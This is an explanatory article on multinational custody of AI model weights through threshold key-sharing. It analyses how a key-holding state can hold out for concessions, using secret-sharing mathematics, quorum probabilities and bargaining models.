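# Holdout Bargaining in Multinational Custody of AI Model Weights

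## AI model weights under keys held by several states

Multinational custody of AI model weights is a proposed arrangement in which several states jointly control a powerful AI model. The project that builds the model encrypts it and splits the decryption key into shares, giving one to each participating state, or key-holder. The model can be unlocked only if enough key-holders cooperate. Holdout bargaining may happen when the willing states are one share short. The state with the missing share can refuse, even if unlocking would do it no harm, until the others give it something in return, such as money, access to the model or a favour on an unrelated matter.

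### What weights are and why states might share them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the finished file holds most of what the developer paid for in the training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

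Model weights are easy to copy and hard to recall. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model. A thief who obtained the weights could modify it too. Running a model also requires hardware, and the recommended hardware for Kimi K3 is 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

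States that pool money and talent to build a model face two risks from each other. The first is that a partner seizes the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the EU at 5%. A joint model would therefore probably sit, at least partly, in American data centres, which the US government could take over.

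The other fear is being cut off, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026),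 and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable. Allied governments had no say in when the interruption began or ended.

Joint custody addresses the first fear better than the second. A key share alone would not have helped anyone in June 2026, because a state that hosts the computers can switch them off regardless of who holds the key. To be safe from a cut-off, the other members would also need an encrypted copy of the weights outside the host country and enough chips to run it. Even then, they would still depend on one another's consent.

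### From joint projects to a 6-of-9 rule

Proposals for multinational AI projects differ in who would belong. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, wanted a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, backed by a global moratorium on development by anyone else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explored a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, and argued that it could be more legitimate and secure than projects run by large technology companies or by one state. In the Oxford *Blueprint*, "bridge powers" (mid-sized economies other than the two leaders) would build frontier models together.

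Meanwhile, computer scientists had been looking for technical ways to divide control of a model. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, proposed dividing a model's parameters among the parties. The danger is that one party could retrain the parameters it lacks. In their experiments, the amount of training this took depended more on which parameters were missing than on how many. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list model splitting among several approaches to "shared model governance" and mention state-backed institutes as possible users.

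The philosopher William MacAskill brought the political and technical ideas together in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model for the project is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. It would have nine founding members:

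- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence;
- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the semiconductor supply chain can't do without.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and host half of the computing power. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree to decrypt them. The stated purpose is to guard against US defection, such as a takeover of the data centres once AGI exists. Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres.

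Two-thirds of nine is six. If each founding member holds one share, this is a 6-of-9 quorum: any six key-holders can unlock the weights, and any four can prevent it by refusing. The United States needs five partners like everyone else, and six of the others could unlock the model without it. (Votes on the project's business follow a separate rule, weighted by equity.)

The proposal is tentative. MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". Its draft treaty has no clause on encryption or key shares. In footnotes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill adds that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. He also concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and offers a milder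 variant in which each founding member can destroy only its own chips. An American government that objected to shared kill switches might well object to shared keys too.

No state is publicly known to have adopted such a scheme, and recent diplomacy has concentrated on other measures. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, six states, including Canada and the Netherlands, and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which prioritises evaluation standards, transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

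### How to split a key

Encryption makes joint custody manageable because the members have to guard a short key rather than a 2.8-terabyte file. Once the project has encrypted the weights and destroyed every readable copy, the file is useless to anyone without the key, which is 256 bits (32 bytes) long in a common modern cipher. Each member can then store a copy of the encrypted file, and it hardly matters if a spy steals one.

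The states must still decide who keeps the key. Encrypting it with another key creates the same problem for the second key, as the cryptographer Adi Shamir noted in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). A single well-guarded copy can be lost in one accident, and each extra copy gives a thief or traitor another chance. Physical locks become impractical as the group grows. Shamir cited a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. For nine states and a quorum of six, the same method takes 126 locks and 56 keys per state.

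Shamir's alternative relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose three states want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 5. They work modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 11. A trusted device picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The secret is the value at x = 0, and each state receives the value at a different nonzero x.

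| State | Calculation | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 | 3 |

States 1 and 3 can recover the secret by combining their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the value goes from 8 to 3, a change of −5, which equals 6 modulo 11. Two steps along the line add 6, so one step adds 3. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. States 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, get the same answer.

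State 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8, modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, 5 with a slope of 3, or 10 with a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the device chose each slope with equal probability, so all eleven secrets remain as likely as they were before. More computing power won't help, because the share alone contains no information about the secret. The scheme needs remainders because in ordinary arithmetic, with a slope of zero or more, a share of 8 would rule out every secret above 8.

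Larger quorums use curves with more bends. For 6-of-9, the device draws five random coefficients, forms a degree-five polynomial and hands out nine points on it. Any six points determine the curve, while five reveal nothing about the secret. A real scheme replaces 11 with a prime larger than the key.

In Shamir's method, each share is about as long as the secret, so splitting the weights directly would give every state a share of several terabytes, while splitting the key would give each a few dozen bytes. Forethought describes distributing "parts" of the encrypted weights, but the newsletter edition suggests Shamir's method "or a similar method", and the practical way to apply it is to split the key.

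Two other properties may matter to states. The project can issue a new set of shares for the same key, so that shares stolen from different sets can't be combined to reconstruct it. The project can also give an important member more than one share. In Shamir's example, a company president holds three shares and can sign cheques alone.

Threshold secret sharing has long been in use. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* gives the example of DNSSEC, the system that authenticates internet addresses, where any five of seven key-holders can rebuild the root key after a disaster. Those key-holders serve as a backup and have no obvious reason to bargain over their shares. Shamir wrote in 1979 that threshold schemes also suit "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but that the veto each member gets "can paralyze the activities of the group".

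### One unlocking, from request to running model

MacAskill's proposal does not specify the steps between six states agreeing to run the model and the model running. The following sequence combines components that other researchers describe. Suppose Canada wants to use the model for a month to look for flaws in the software that controls power grids.

1. Canada, the requester, tells the other eight key-holders which version of the model it wants to run, in which data centre, with what software, for what purpose and for how long.
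2. The data centre prepares a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that protects code and data even from the hardware's owner, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. The chip produces signed evidence of the program it has loaded, and the key-holders compare this with the request.
3. Each key-holder decides. Those that agree encrypt their shares so that only this environment can read them, and send them in. Canada contributes its own share and needs five more. A state that doesn't answer has the same effect as one that refuses.
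4. With five shares, the environment can do nothing. When the sixth arrives it computes the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and deletes the shares.
5. The model runs. Canadian engineers send it code and receive its answers, but never see the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out what the surroundings might look like: "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, which run only authorised software and limit how much data can leave.
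6. After a month the hardware erases the key and the readable weights. The encrypted file stays where it was.

In 1979 Shamir described a small version of steps 4 and 6, a cheque-signing machine that accepts any three executives' cards, generates a temporary copy of the signature key and later destroys it. Doing the same for a frontier AI model is much harder. In 2025 Reuel and colleagues called shared governance through trusted hardware hypothetical. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the protected mode of AI chips as limited to one chip at a time, with newer products expected to lift that limit. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Protected computing for weights ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked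 eighth, though the module still has to be designed and built.

Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout avoids the need for trusted hardware, but Reuel and colleagues put the slowdown at about a hundredfold. That is probably prohibitive for a model that already needs dozens of accelerators.

### Handing over the key once or approving each session

The procedure above ends with erasure. A simpler version would rebuild the key once and give it to the requester. The two procedures lead to very different bargains.

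A one-time release ends custody, because the requester can then copy the key, decrypt the weights whenever it likes and pass them on. The other shares become worthless. Each key-holder therefore has only one chance to bargain, with all future use of the model at stake. Even a key-holder that doesn't want payment has good reason to hesitate, since it can't withdraw its consent later.

If the key-holders approve each session separately, each consent covers one month or one task. A state that dislikes how Canada used the model can refuse the next session. It can also ask for something in return for its consent, and by then Canada may have come to rely on the model. Approval by session reduces what a state can gain from each holdout but creates many more occasions to hold out.

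Repeated approval also demands more of the technology. In the six steps above, the shares themselves enter the hardware, and the key-holders must trust it to delete them. Threshold decryption removes that risk. Each party uses its share to perform part of the decryption and sends in only the result, so nobody ever assembles the key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates this with three sites that jointly fit a small medical regression. All three must contribute, each keeps its own share, and the result matches the unencrypted calculation to within about two parts in a trillion. A custody scheme could apply the same technique to the short key that protects the weights, without running the whole model under encryption. The readable weights would still exist inside the hardware during a session, and if they leaked, the session would in effect become a one-time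 release.

Forethought doesn't say which version it means. The purpose of its proposal suggests approval for each session, because a key handed over once to a data centre on American soil would offer little protection against an American takeover of the centre.

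## How a key-holder becomes the last one needed

A state can demand something in return for its consent only if the others can't reach the quorum without it. How often that happens depends on the size of the quorum and on how many of the other states would consent without asking for anything.

### Vetoes and pivotal states

Under a 9-of-9 rule every key-holder has a veto, because the other eight shares reveal nothing about the key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had this problem in its 2025 election, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held part of the key to the encrypted votes, and the count required all three parts. One trustee accidentally lost his, so the association had to annul the election and rerun it under a 2-of-3 rule. A trustee who wanted something from the association could have caused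 the same failure on purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposed treaties that would create such vetoes deliberately. The signatories would hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key.

A lower quorum means that more key-holders must refuse to stop an unlocking. Under an m-of-n quorum, it takes n − m + 1 refusals, or four under 6-of-9. Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019), in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, use the same count to calculate the cost of sabotage. If each key-holder forfeits a deposit when it refuses, stopping the system costs one deposit under 9-of-9 and four under 6-of-9.

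A single state therefore has bargaining power under 6-of-9 only when exactly five of the other eight are willing. If six or more are willing, the requester doesn't need its share, and if four or fewer are, its share isn't enough. Similarly, in *Bargaining for Assembly*, an economics paper on land purchases, Sarkar and Gupta (2022) call a seller "critical" if every combination of plots that would suit the buyer includes that seller's plot. Every seller is critical when the buyer needs all the plots, but there may be no critical seller when there are plots to spare.

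Several states can be pivotal at once. If exactly six are willing, the requester needs all six, and any of them could start to bargain.

### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose that each state is willing with probability p, whatever the others decide, and that an unwilling state refuses at any price. A given state is pivotal if exactly m − 1 of the other n − 1 are willing. The probability is

C(n − 1, m − 1) × p^(m−1) × (1 − p)^(n−m)

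The first factor is the number of ways to choose the willing states. Under 6-of-9, there are 56 ways to choose five of the other eight states. At p = 0.9, the chance that a particular five are willing and the other three are not is 0.9^5 × 0.1^3, or about 0.06%, and multiplying by 56 gives 3.3%. Under 9-of-9, all eight others must be willing, and the probability of that is 0.9^8, or 43%.

| Chance that each state is willing | Given state pivotal, 9-of-9 | Given state pivotal, 6-of-9 | Enough willing states, 9-of-9 | Enough willing states, 6-of-9 |
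|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 3.3% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 28% | 1% | 48% |

When p falls to 0.6, the ranking reverses. On average, 4.8 of the other eight states are then willing, and the most likely number is five, which makes the remaining state pivotal under 6-of-9. In general, a state is most likely to be pivotal when p equals (m − 1)/(n − 1), which is 62.5% for 6-of-9 and 100% for 9-of-9. The 1.7% for unanimity is not reassuring, because holdouts are rare there only because genuine objections have already blocked almost every request.

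If the requester holds a share, as Canada did in the earlier example, its consent is certain, so the count covers only the other seven states. That changes the 6-of-9 figures only slightly, to 2.3% and 29%.

The assumption that states decide independently matters much more. Allies tend to like and dislike the same requests. Suppose half of all requests are routine, with p = 0.9, and half are contentious, with p = 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but under 6-of-9 a given state is pivotal only 4% of the time, because the number of other states willing is usually well above or well below five. Under 9-of-9 the figure rises from 1.7% to about 22%.

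States may also decide as blocs. In the 6-of-9 proposal, the founders are five intelligence partners and four chip-supply states. If each group always acted together, either could block any unlocking, and the quorum would work like a 2-of-2 rule.

### Waiting to be last

When exactly six states are willing, all six start with the same power to refuse, but that changes once some of them have committed themselves. Suppose Canada has paid four of the others for consent that they can't take back. Canada now needs only the fifth, and if that state refuses, Canada will have spent its money for nothing. The fifth state knows this, and it is the only one of the five that can still threaten to refuse.

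*Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) analyzes the same situation for a developer who needs every plot on a site and bargains with the owners one at a time. If each sale is final, each owner gets a higher price than the previous one, because the developer can't recover what it has already spent. If the developer can cancel earlier purchases, or buys options instead of plots, all the owners get the same price. An equivalent custody scheme would make consents, and any concessions promised for them, lapse unless the quorum is complete.

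The owners in that model can't choose their place in the queue. In *The Hold-Out Problem* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2000), they can stay away from the negotiating table, and they have a reason to because being last may be an advantage. *A model of seller holdout*, also by Menezes and Pitchford, found that with two sellers such delay requires complementarity, meaning that the objects are worth more together than apart, and that delay is more likely when complementarity is stronger. Key shares are an extreme case, since five shares out of a required six are worth nothing. A state can also stall in respectable ways, such as asking for a legal review or saying that its parliament must debate the request, and the requester can't easily tell whether the delay is genuine.

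Laboratory evidence is less clear. In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011), people played buyers and sellers of land for real money. Sellers bargained harder when the buyer dealt with them in sequence, and contracts that bound the buyer even if the other purchase failed led to more delay and more failed deals. But going last gave sellers no advantage. When one seller had an advantage under those contracts, it was the first, and most sellers preferred to go first. The experiment had only two sellers and delay cost them nothing, so it is weak evidence about nine governments under time pressure. Still, it suggests that a state that waits may be taking a bigger risk than the theory implies, because the requester might give up before reaching it.

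### Hiding the count

A state can become last on purpose only if it knows how many others have consented. Miceli and Segerson note that property developers often use secret buying agents to hide the size of a development. That wouldn't work here, because the key-holders know the quorum from the start. The project could still hide the running count of consents, for example by having all states submit sealed answers at the same time.

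Under 6-of-9 this could help a good deal. At p = 0.9, a state that refuses in the hope of payment has a 3.3% chance of being the one the requester needs. Otherwise it gains nothing and annoys an ally. Under 9-of-9 this doesn't help, because each state already knows that its share is indispensable. Even under 6-of-9, the protection weakens if the requester can ask again, because the refusing states learn from a failed first round that their shares were worth something.

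Simultaneous offers can also remove the queue. If a developer knows what each plot is worth to its owner, it can make every owner a take-it-or-leave-it offer of exactly that amount at the same time. The owners accept and the developer keeps the whole gain, as Menezes and Pitchford point out. This works only if the owners believe that the developer won't come back with a better offer, which a government that badly needs a model will find hard to promise.

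Secrecy about payments, by contrast, may do harm. In *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009) studied a buyer who needs every seller but can walk away. When all the sellers can see all the offers, the deal can go through with almost no loss from delay, and the buyer can keep about half the gain. The talks collapse if each seller sees only its own offer. The buyer's best leverage is the threat to leave, and sellers stop believing it if the buyer may have made hidden deals that make leaving unattractive. A custody agreement might therefore work best if it kept secret who has consented but disclosed what anyone has been promised.

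### Withholding a share to learn the secret

Cryptographers have studied a different reason to hold back. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume that each party wants first to learn the secret and second to have as few others as possible learn it. The parties broadcast their shares simultaneously. Under a 6-of-9 rule, each state faces the following outcomes.

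| Other states that send | If this state sends | If this state withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Nobody learns the secret | Nobody learns the secret |
| 4 | Only the four silent states learn it | Nobody learns it |
| 5 | All nine learn it | This state and the three other silent states learn it |
| 6 or more | All nine learn it | All nine learn it |

Withholding never leaves the state worse off than sending, and it leaves the state better off when four or five others send. Game theorists say that withholding "weakly dominates" sending. All nine states can reason this way, and if they do, none of them sends anything.

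Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows when the last one comes. Nobody would send a share in the last round, so nobody has a reason to send one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague avoid this problem by using chance. In their simplest version, three parties toss coins and each sends its share only if its coin lands heads. A party that tosses heads but withholds its share learns the secret alone if both others also toss heads, which has a probability of one quarter. Otherwise the others see that it cheated and stop, and nobody learns the secret. If the round fails without cheating, the parties receive new shares and try again. The full protocol coordinates the coins so that two parties can't accidentally reveal the secret to the third. Cryptographers still work on this game, for instance in *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025).

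A holdout, by contrast, is willing to let the requester use the model in exchange for payment. Yakira and colleagues observe that research on rational secret sharing covers only the wish to be the only party to learn the secret. Technology can address that wish. If the shares go only to protected hardware, as in the Canadian example, a state that withholds its share learns nothing from the others, but it can still demand payment. Halpern and Teague's problem would matter more in a one-time release where the states published their shares, especially if one of them wanted the model for itself.

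### When states must consent again

Even if the key-holders approve a long period of use, several events can require their consent again.

- **A new data centre.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few physical locations, so that inspectors can monitor how it is used. If the key-holders have approved only those sites, a move to another site needs their agreement.
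- **Fine-tuning.** Further training produces a new set of weights. States that agreed to run the old version may object to the new one, and if the project encrypts it under a new key, every member needs a new share.
- **A software update.** *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system whose key servers release their shares only to protected hardware that proves it is running approved code. Changed code fails the check until someone approves it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on chips that enforce agreed rules, proposes different quorums for different changes: a supermajority for an update of the whole system, and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range.
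- **Replacement of shares.** After a theft or a change of membership, the project must issue new shares. If nobody has kept the whole key, the existing key-holders have to produce them together, and some may refuse.

Good security creates some of these events. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) discusses decryption shares that work only for a stated period, so that a coalition can't sell current and future access in a single sale. In a custody scheme, a share tied to March would be useless in April, and the requester would have to ask again.

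A state's chance of being pivotal at least once grows with repeated requests. If each state approves a request with probability p = 0.9, a given state is pivotal in 3.3% of requests under a 6-of-9 threshold. Over twelve monthly requests, each with fresh and independent decisions, its chance of being pivotal at least once is about one in three.

A state may also refuse an update for reasons unrelated to payment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty whose rules run on the chips and change only when all or most members sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the update that fixes this, and so remain the only member not bound by them. Ordinary concessions would probably not persuade it to sign.

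### Votes and keys

A state may have an indispensable vote without having an indispensable key share. Under Forethought's proposed rules, the United States can settle most questions alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights, need two-thirds. The other members have at most 48%, so the United States can block any major decision. It can't block decryption, because six other founders can decrypt the weights without it.

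The smaller founders may also be pivotal in a vote. The other eight have 15% between them, which brings the founders' total to 67%. If a major decision requires two-thirds of all the equity, the founders together exceed that threshold by only a third of a percentage point. If no later members supported a proposal, almost any founder could then defeat it by voting against it. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but its draft treaty does not.

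A requester that needs both a vote and an unlocking may need the agreement of different states at each stage. If Canada's month of work on power grids counted as a deployment, Canada would need the American vote but not the American share. The other founders could unlock the model after losing the vote, unless the hardware also required proof that the vote had passed. Such a check would give the United States a veto over decryption, which the split key was meant to avoid. Conversely, any four of the smaller founders, with about 7.5% of the votes if their holdings were equal, could withhold their shares after the project had voted to go ahead.

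## What the last key-holder can demand

Suppose Canada has every consent it needs to run the model except one. Running the model would be worth V to Canada, which gets nothing without the last consent. The last key-holder neither gains nor loses if the model runs. Canada could then pay any amount between zero and V and leave both states at least as well off as with no deal, so they have to bargain over the price. Economists usually start from an equal split, in which Canada pays V/2 and keeps V/2.

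### Why half

The standard argument for an equal split comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 set out four conditions that a bargain between two parties should meet:

- The parties leave no possible gain unclaimed.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Measuring one party's gains in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties would have passed over anyway doesn't change the deal.

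The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains, each measured against what that party would have without a deal. If Canada pays p, the product is p × (V − p), which is largest when p = V/2. With V at $80 million, a payment of $40 million gives 40 × 40 = 1,600, while $50 million gives 50 × 30 = 1,500.

Haggling can lead to the same result if the two states take turns making offers and each round of delay leaves both worse off. If they are equally patient and the rounds are short, they should agree at once on a nearly equal split. If waiting hurts one state more, that state gets less.

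The result also holds when the payment isn't money. Suppose the last key-holder wants Canada's support in an unrelated trade dispute, and each dollar this costs Canada is worth only 40 cents to the key-holder. The product becomes 0.4p × (V − p), which is still largest at p = V/2. Canada gives up as much as before, but the key-holder receives only V/5.

Nash's solution is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because it assumes that each state knows what the deal is worth to both, that they can make binding promises, and that they are equally skilled at bargaining.

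### Paying at signature or on unlocking

Now suppose Canada needs two key-holders and bargains with them one at a time. It pays each state when that state signs, and it can't recover the money.

We solve this by starting with the second state. By the time Canada bargains with it, Canada has already made the first payment and cannot recover it, even if the second bargain fails. The second bargain is therefore over the whole of V, and the second state gets V/2. Canada can foresee this when it bargains with the first state. The first signature only lets Canada go on to a bargain from which it will keep V/2, so Canada and the first state divide that amount and each gets V/4.

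Each additional key-holder halves what Canada, the requester, keeps. With n key-holders, the last gets V/2, the one before it gets V/4, and so on, leaving Canada with V/2^n. With nine key-holders, Canada keeps V/512, or about 0.2% of V. By the time it bargains with the ninth, it has already paid the other eight a total of almost V/2.

The order reverses if Canada pays only when the model is unlocked. Suppose Canada has promised the first state p on those terms. If the second state refuses, Canada owes nothing, so the second bargain is over V − p, and Canada and the second state each get half of that. In the first bargain, the first state gains p and Canada gains (V − p)/2. The product of these gains, p × (V − p)/2, is largest at p = V/2. The first state therefore gets V/2, and the second gets half of what remains, V/4.

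The first state to sign does so well because the second state bears part of the cost. Each extra dollar Canada promises the first state leaves one dollar less for Canada and the second state to split, so it costs Canada only 50 cents.

| Terms, with two key-holders | First state | Second state | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment at signature | V/4 | V/2 | V/4 |
| Payment on unlocking | V/2 | V/4 | V/4 |
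| Payment on unlocking, each price set as if the other were fixed | V/3 | V/3 | V/3 |

The last row gives the equal prices that Miceli and Segerson found for a developer who can cancel earlier purchases. These prices follow if each pair of negotiators takes the other payment as given, so that nobody tries to shift costs onto the next state in the queue. With two key-holders, each payment p then equals half of V − p, which gives V/3. With nine, the requester and each key-holder get V/10 apiece. That is about fifty times what the requester keeps in the sequential bargains, so its share depends heavily on how far the negotiators look ahead.

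In the sequential model, the date of payment affects which key-holder does best, but Canada keeps V/4 either way. The date does greatly change Canada's risk. If the second state turns out to be impossible to persuade, Canada loses V/4 when payment is due at signature and nothing when it is due on unlocking.

The halving also assumes that every key-holder bargains as well as the requester. If each could extract only a tenth of what was at stake in its own talks, a requester paying nine states at signature would keep 0.9^9 of V, or 39%. That is much more than the 0.2% left by repeated halving, but the requester still loses most of the value through modest individual demands.

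Under the 6-of-9 quorum, if exactly five other states are willing to deal, the sequential model leaves Canada with V/32, or 3.1% of V. Canada must also cover its own costs, such as preparing the data centre and months of diplomacy. If those costs exceed V/32, Canada is better off never asking.

A requester could do better by committing in advance to drop the request if anyone holds out. *A General Theory of Holdouts* (Yu, 2025) studies company takeovers and debt restructuring, where an owner may refuse an offer to profit from everyone else's acceptance. Contracts conditional on everyone's acceptance solve this problem if the buyer can commit to calling off the deal if anyone refuses. Otherwise, the buyer has to make different offers. A split key keeps the model locked after a refusal, but it doesn't prevent Canada from returning a week later with more money.

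### What the key-holder has to lose

Even without rules on what a holdout may receive, several things can push the price below V/2. One is the key-holder's own interest in the result. Suppose Canada's work on power grids would also reveal flaws in the key-holder's grid, and fixing them is worth b to the key-holder. The deal is then worth V + b in total, and an equal split gives each state (V + b)/2. The key-holder gets b of its share from the work itself, so Canada pays only (V − b)/2. With V at $80 million and b at $20 million, the price drops from $40 million to $30 million. If b is as large as V, Canada pays nothing.

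If unlocking would harm the key-holder by an amount h, the same calculation gives a price of (V + h)/2. Such a state has a genuine objection and is asking partly for compensation, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a holdout that has made up the harm to raise its price.

Canada can also threaten to retaliate. Suppose it says it will leave a joint research programme if the talks fail. Leaving would cost the key-holder $30 million and Canada $10 million. The key-holder would lose $20 million more than Canada, and half of that difference comes off the price, so Canada pays $30 million instead of $40 million. A threat that would cost both states equally doesn't change the price. The key-holder must also believe that Canada would give up $10 million to punish it once there was nothing left to gain.

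States with equal key shares may be able to demand very different concessions. The United States would host half of the computing power in Forethought's proposal, so it could threaten the other members with much more than New Zealand could. It could demand more in return for its approval, and would probably have to concede less to get approval from the others.

Reputation works in a similar way if the states expect to need each other again. A state that takes V/2 from Canada, and then faces the same demand when it makes a request of equal value, ends up where it started. This restrains holdouts best when all the members make frequent, similar requests. It is a weak restraint when one request is worth far more than any likely later one, or when the key-holder has little use for the model. Some governments accept the damage to their reputation. Hungary, for example, has repeatedly held up EU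 decisions while seeking concessions. The requester also acquires a reputation, because once it pays one holdout, the other key-holders learn that they can gain by refusing.

### Other models and the passage of time

Canada might be able to do some of the work with a different model, whose value to it is W. If Canada can use that model while it negotiates, only the difference in value is at stake, and the equal-split price is (V − W)/2. With V at $80 million, an alternative worth 80% as much cuts the price from $40 million to $8 million.

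An alternative helps Canada less if Canada has to end the talks to take it, for instance by committing its data centre to another project. If the alternative were worth $30 million, Canada's threat to leave would not be credible, because Canada gets $40 million by staying and splitting the gain. At $64 million the threat is credible, so the key-holder has to leave Canada at least that much and can charge no more than $16 million.

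An open-weight model gives Canada an alternative during the talks that nobody can withdraw. Access to another country's closed model is less dependable, as the cut-off of June 2026 showed. Some proposals would deliberately remove these alternatives. If the moratorium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed worked, W would be close to zero, and every pivotal key-holder could ask for close to V/2.

Open-weight models also limit how long a holdout can wait. The best of them are some months behind the strongest closed models. Suppose the model in custody is as good as the best closed one and is worth the same amount each month until an equally good open-weight model appears. The table shows what this implies for a key-holder that can block all use of the model until then.

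| Lag of open-weight models | Equal-split price at the start | Value lost in the first month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months of use | 33% |
| 6 months | 3 months of use | 17% |
| 12 months | 6 months of use | 8% |

The last key-holder can demand less as the value of using the weights falls. With a six-month lag, a key-holder that stalls for three months has half as much left to bargain over. If the states approve each month of use separately, the last key-holder can demand half a month's value, whatever the lag.

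Depreciation can also bring the two states closer to an equal split of the gain. In the turn-taking model, a state's share depends on how fast its own gains shrink while it waits, compared with the other's. Suppose Canada's gains shrink by 15% a month, because attackers are already probing its grid, and the key-holder's shrink by 5%. The key-holder then gets 15/(15 + 5), or 75% of the gain. If the AI model also loses 17% of its value each month, the monthly losses become 32% and 22%, and the key-holder's share falls to 32/54, or about 59%.

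The lag before an open-weight model matches the one in custody is only a rough guide to how much the last key-holder can demand. An open-weight model might match it on general tests and still be much worse at finding software flaws. Developers might also decline to publish a model with dangerous abilities, so no equal would appear on schedule. On the other hand, much of the value in security work comes from finding a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it too, and that value could vanish well before the lag is over.

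### When the states don't know each other's limits

So far, holding out has redistributed money without preventing any deals. If both states know all the values, they have no reason to delay a deal or fail to reach one. Real negotiations fail partly because each side has to guess what the other would accept.

Suppose the key-holder makes one final demand, knowing only that unlocking is worth between zero and $80 million to Canada, with every amount equally likely. If it demands p million dollars, Canada accepts with probability (80 − p)/80, so the expected payment in millions is p × (80 − p)/80, which is largest at p = 40. Canada refuses that demand whenever unlocking is worth less than $40 million to it, which happens half the time, even though unlocking would have benefited Canada and harmed nobody. Asking Canada for the true figure won't help, because Canada would understate it.

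Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, trace the general version of this problem to a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. When it is uncertain whether a trade is worth making, the party that sets the price has an incentive to push it too far in its own favor, which causes some good deals to be lost. Avoiding this takes coercion or outside money. The problem gets worse with many owners. Any of them could be the reluctant one, so a voluntary scheme has to pay each owner close to the most that any owner might want, and the chance of a deal dwindles as the number of owners grows.

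Suppose nine states each hold a share of the key, and a requester with no share needs all nine to unlock the weights. Unlocking is worth $60 million to the requester. Domestic opposition would cost each government between zero and $10 million, and only that government knows how much. The total cost averages $45 million and is below $60 million about 96% of the time, so the deal is nearly always worth making.

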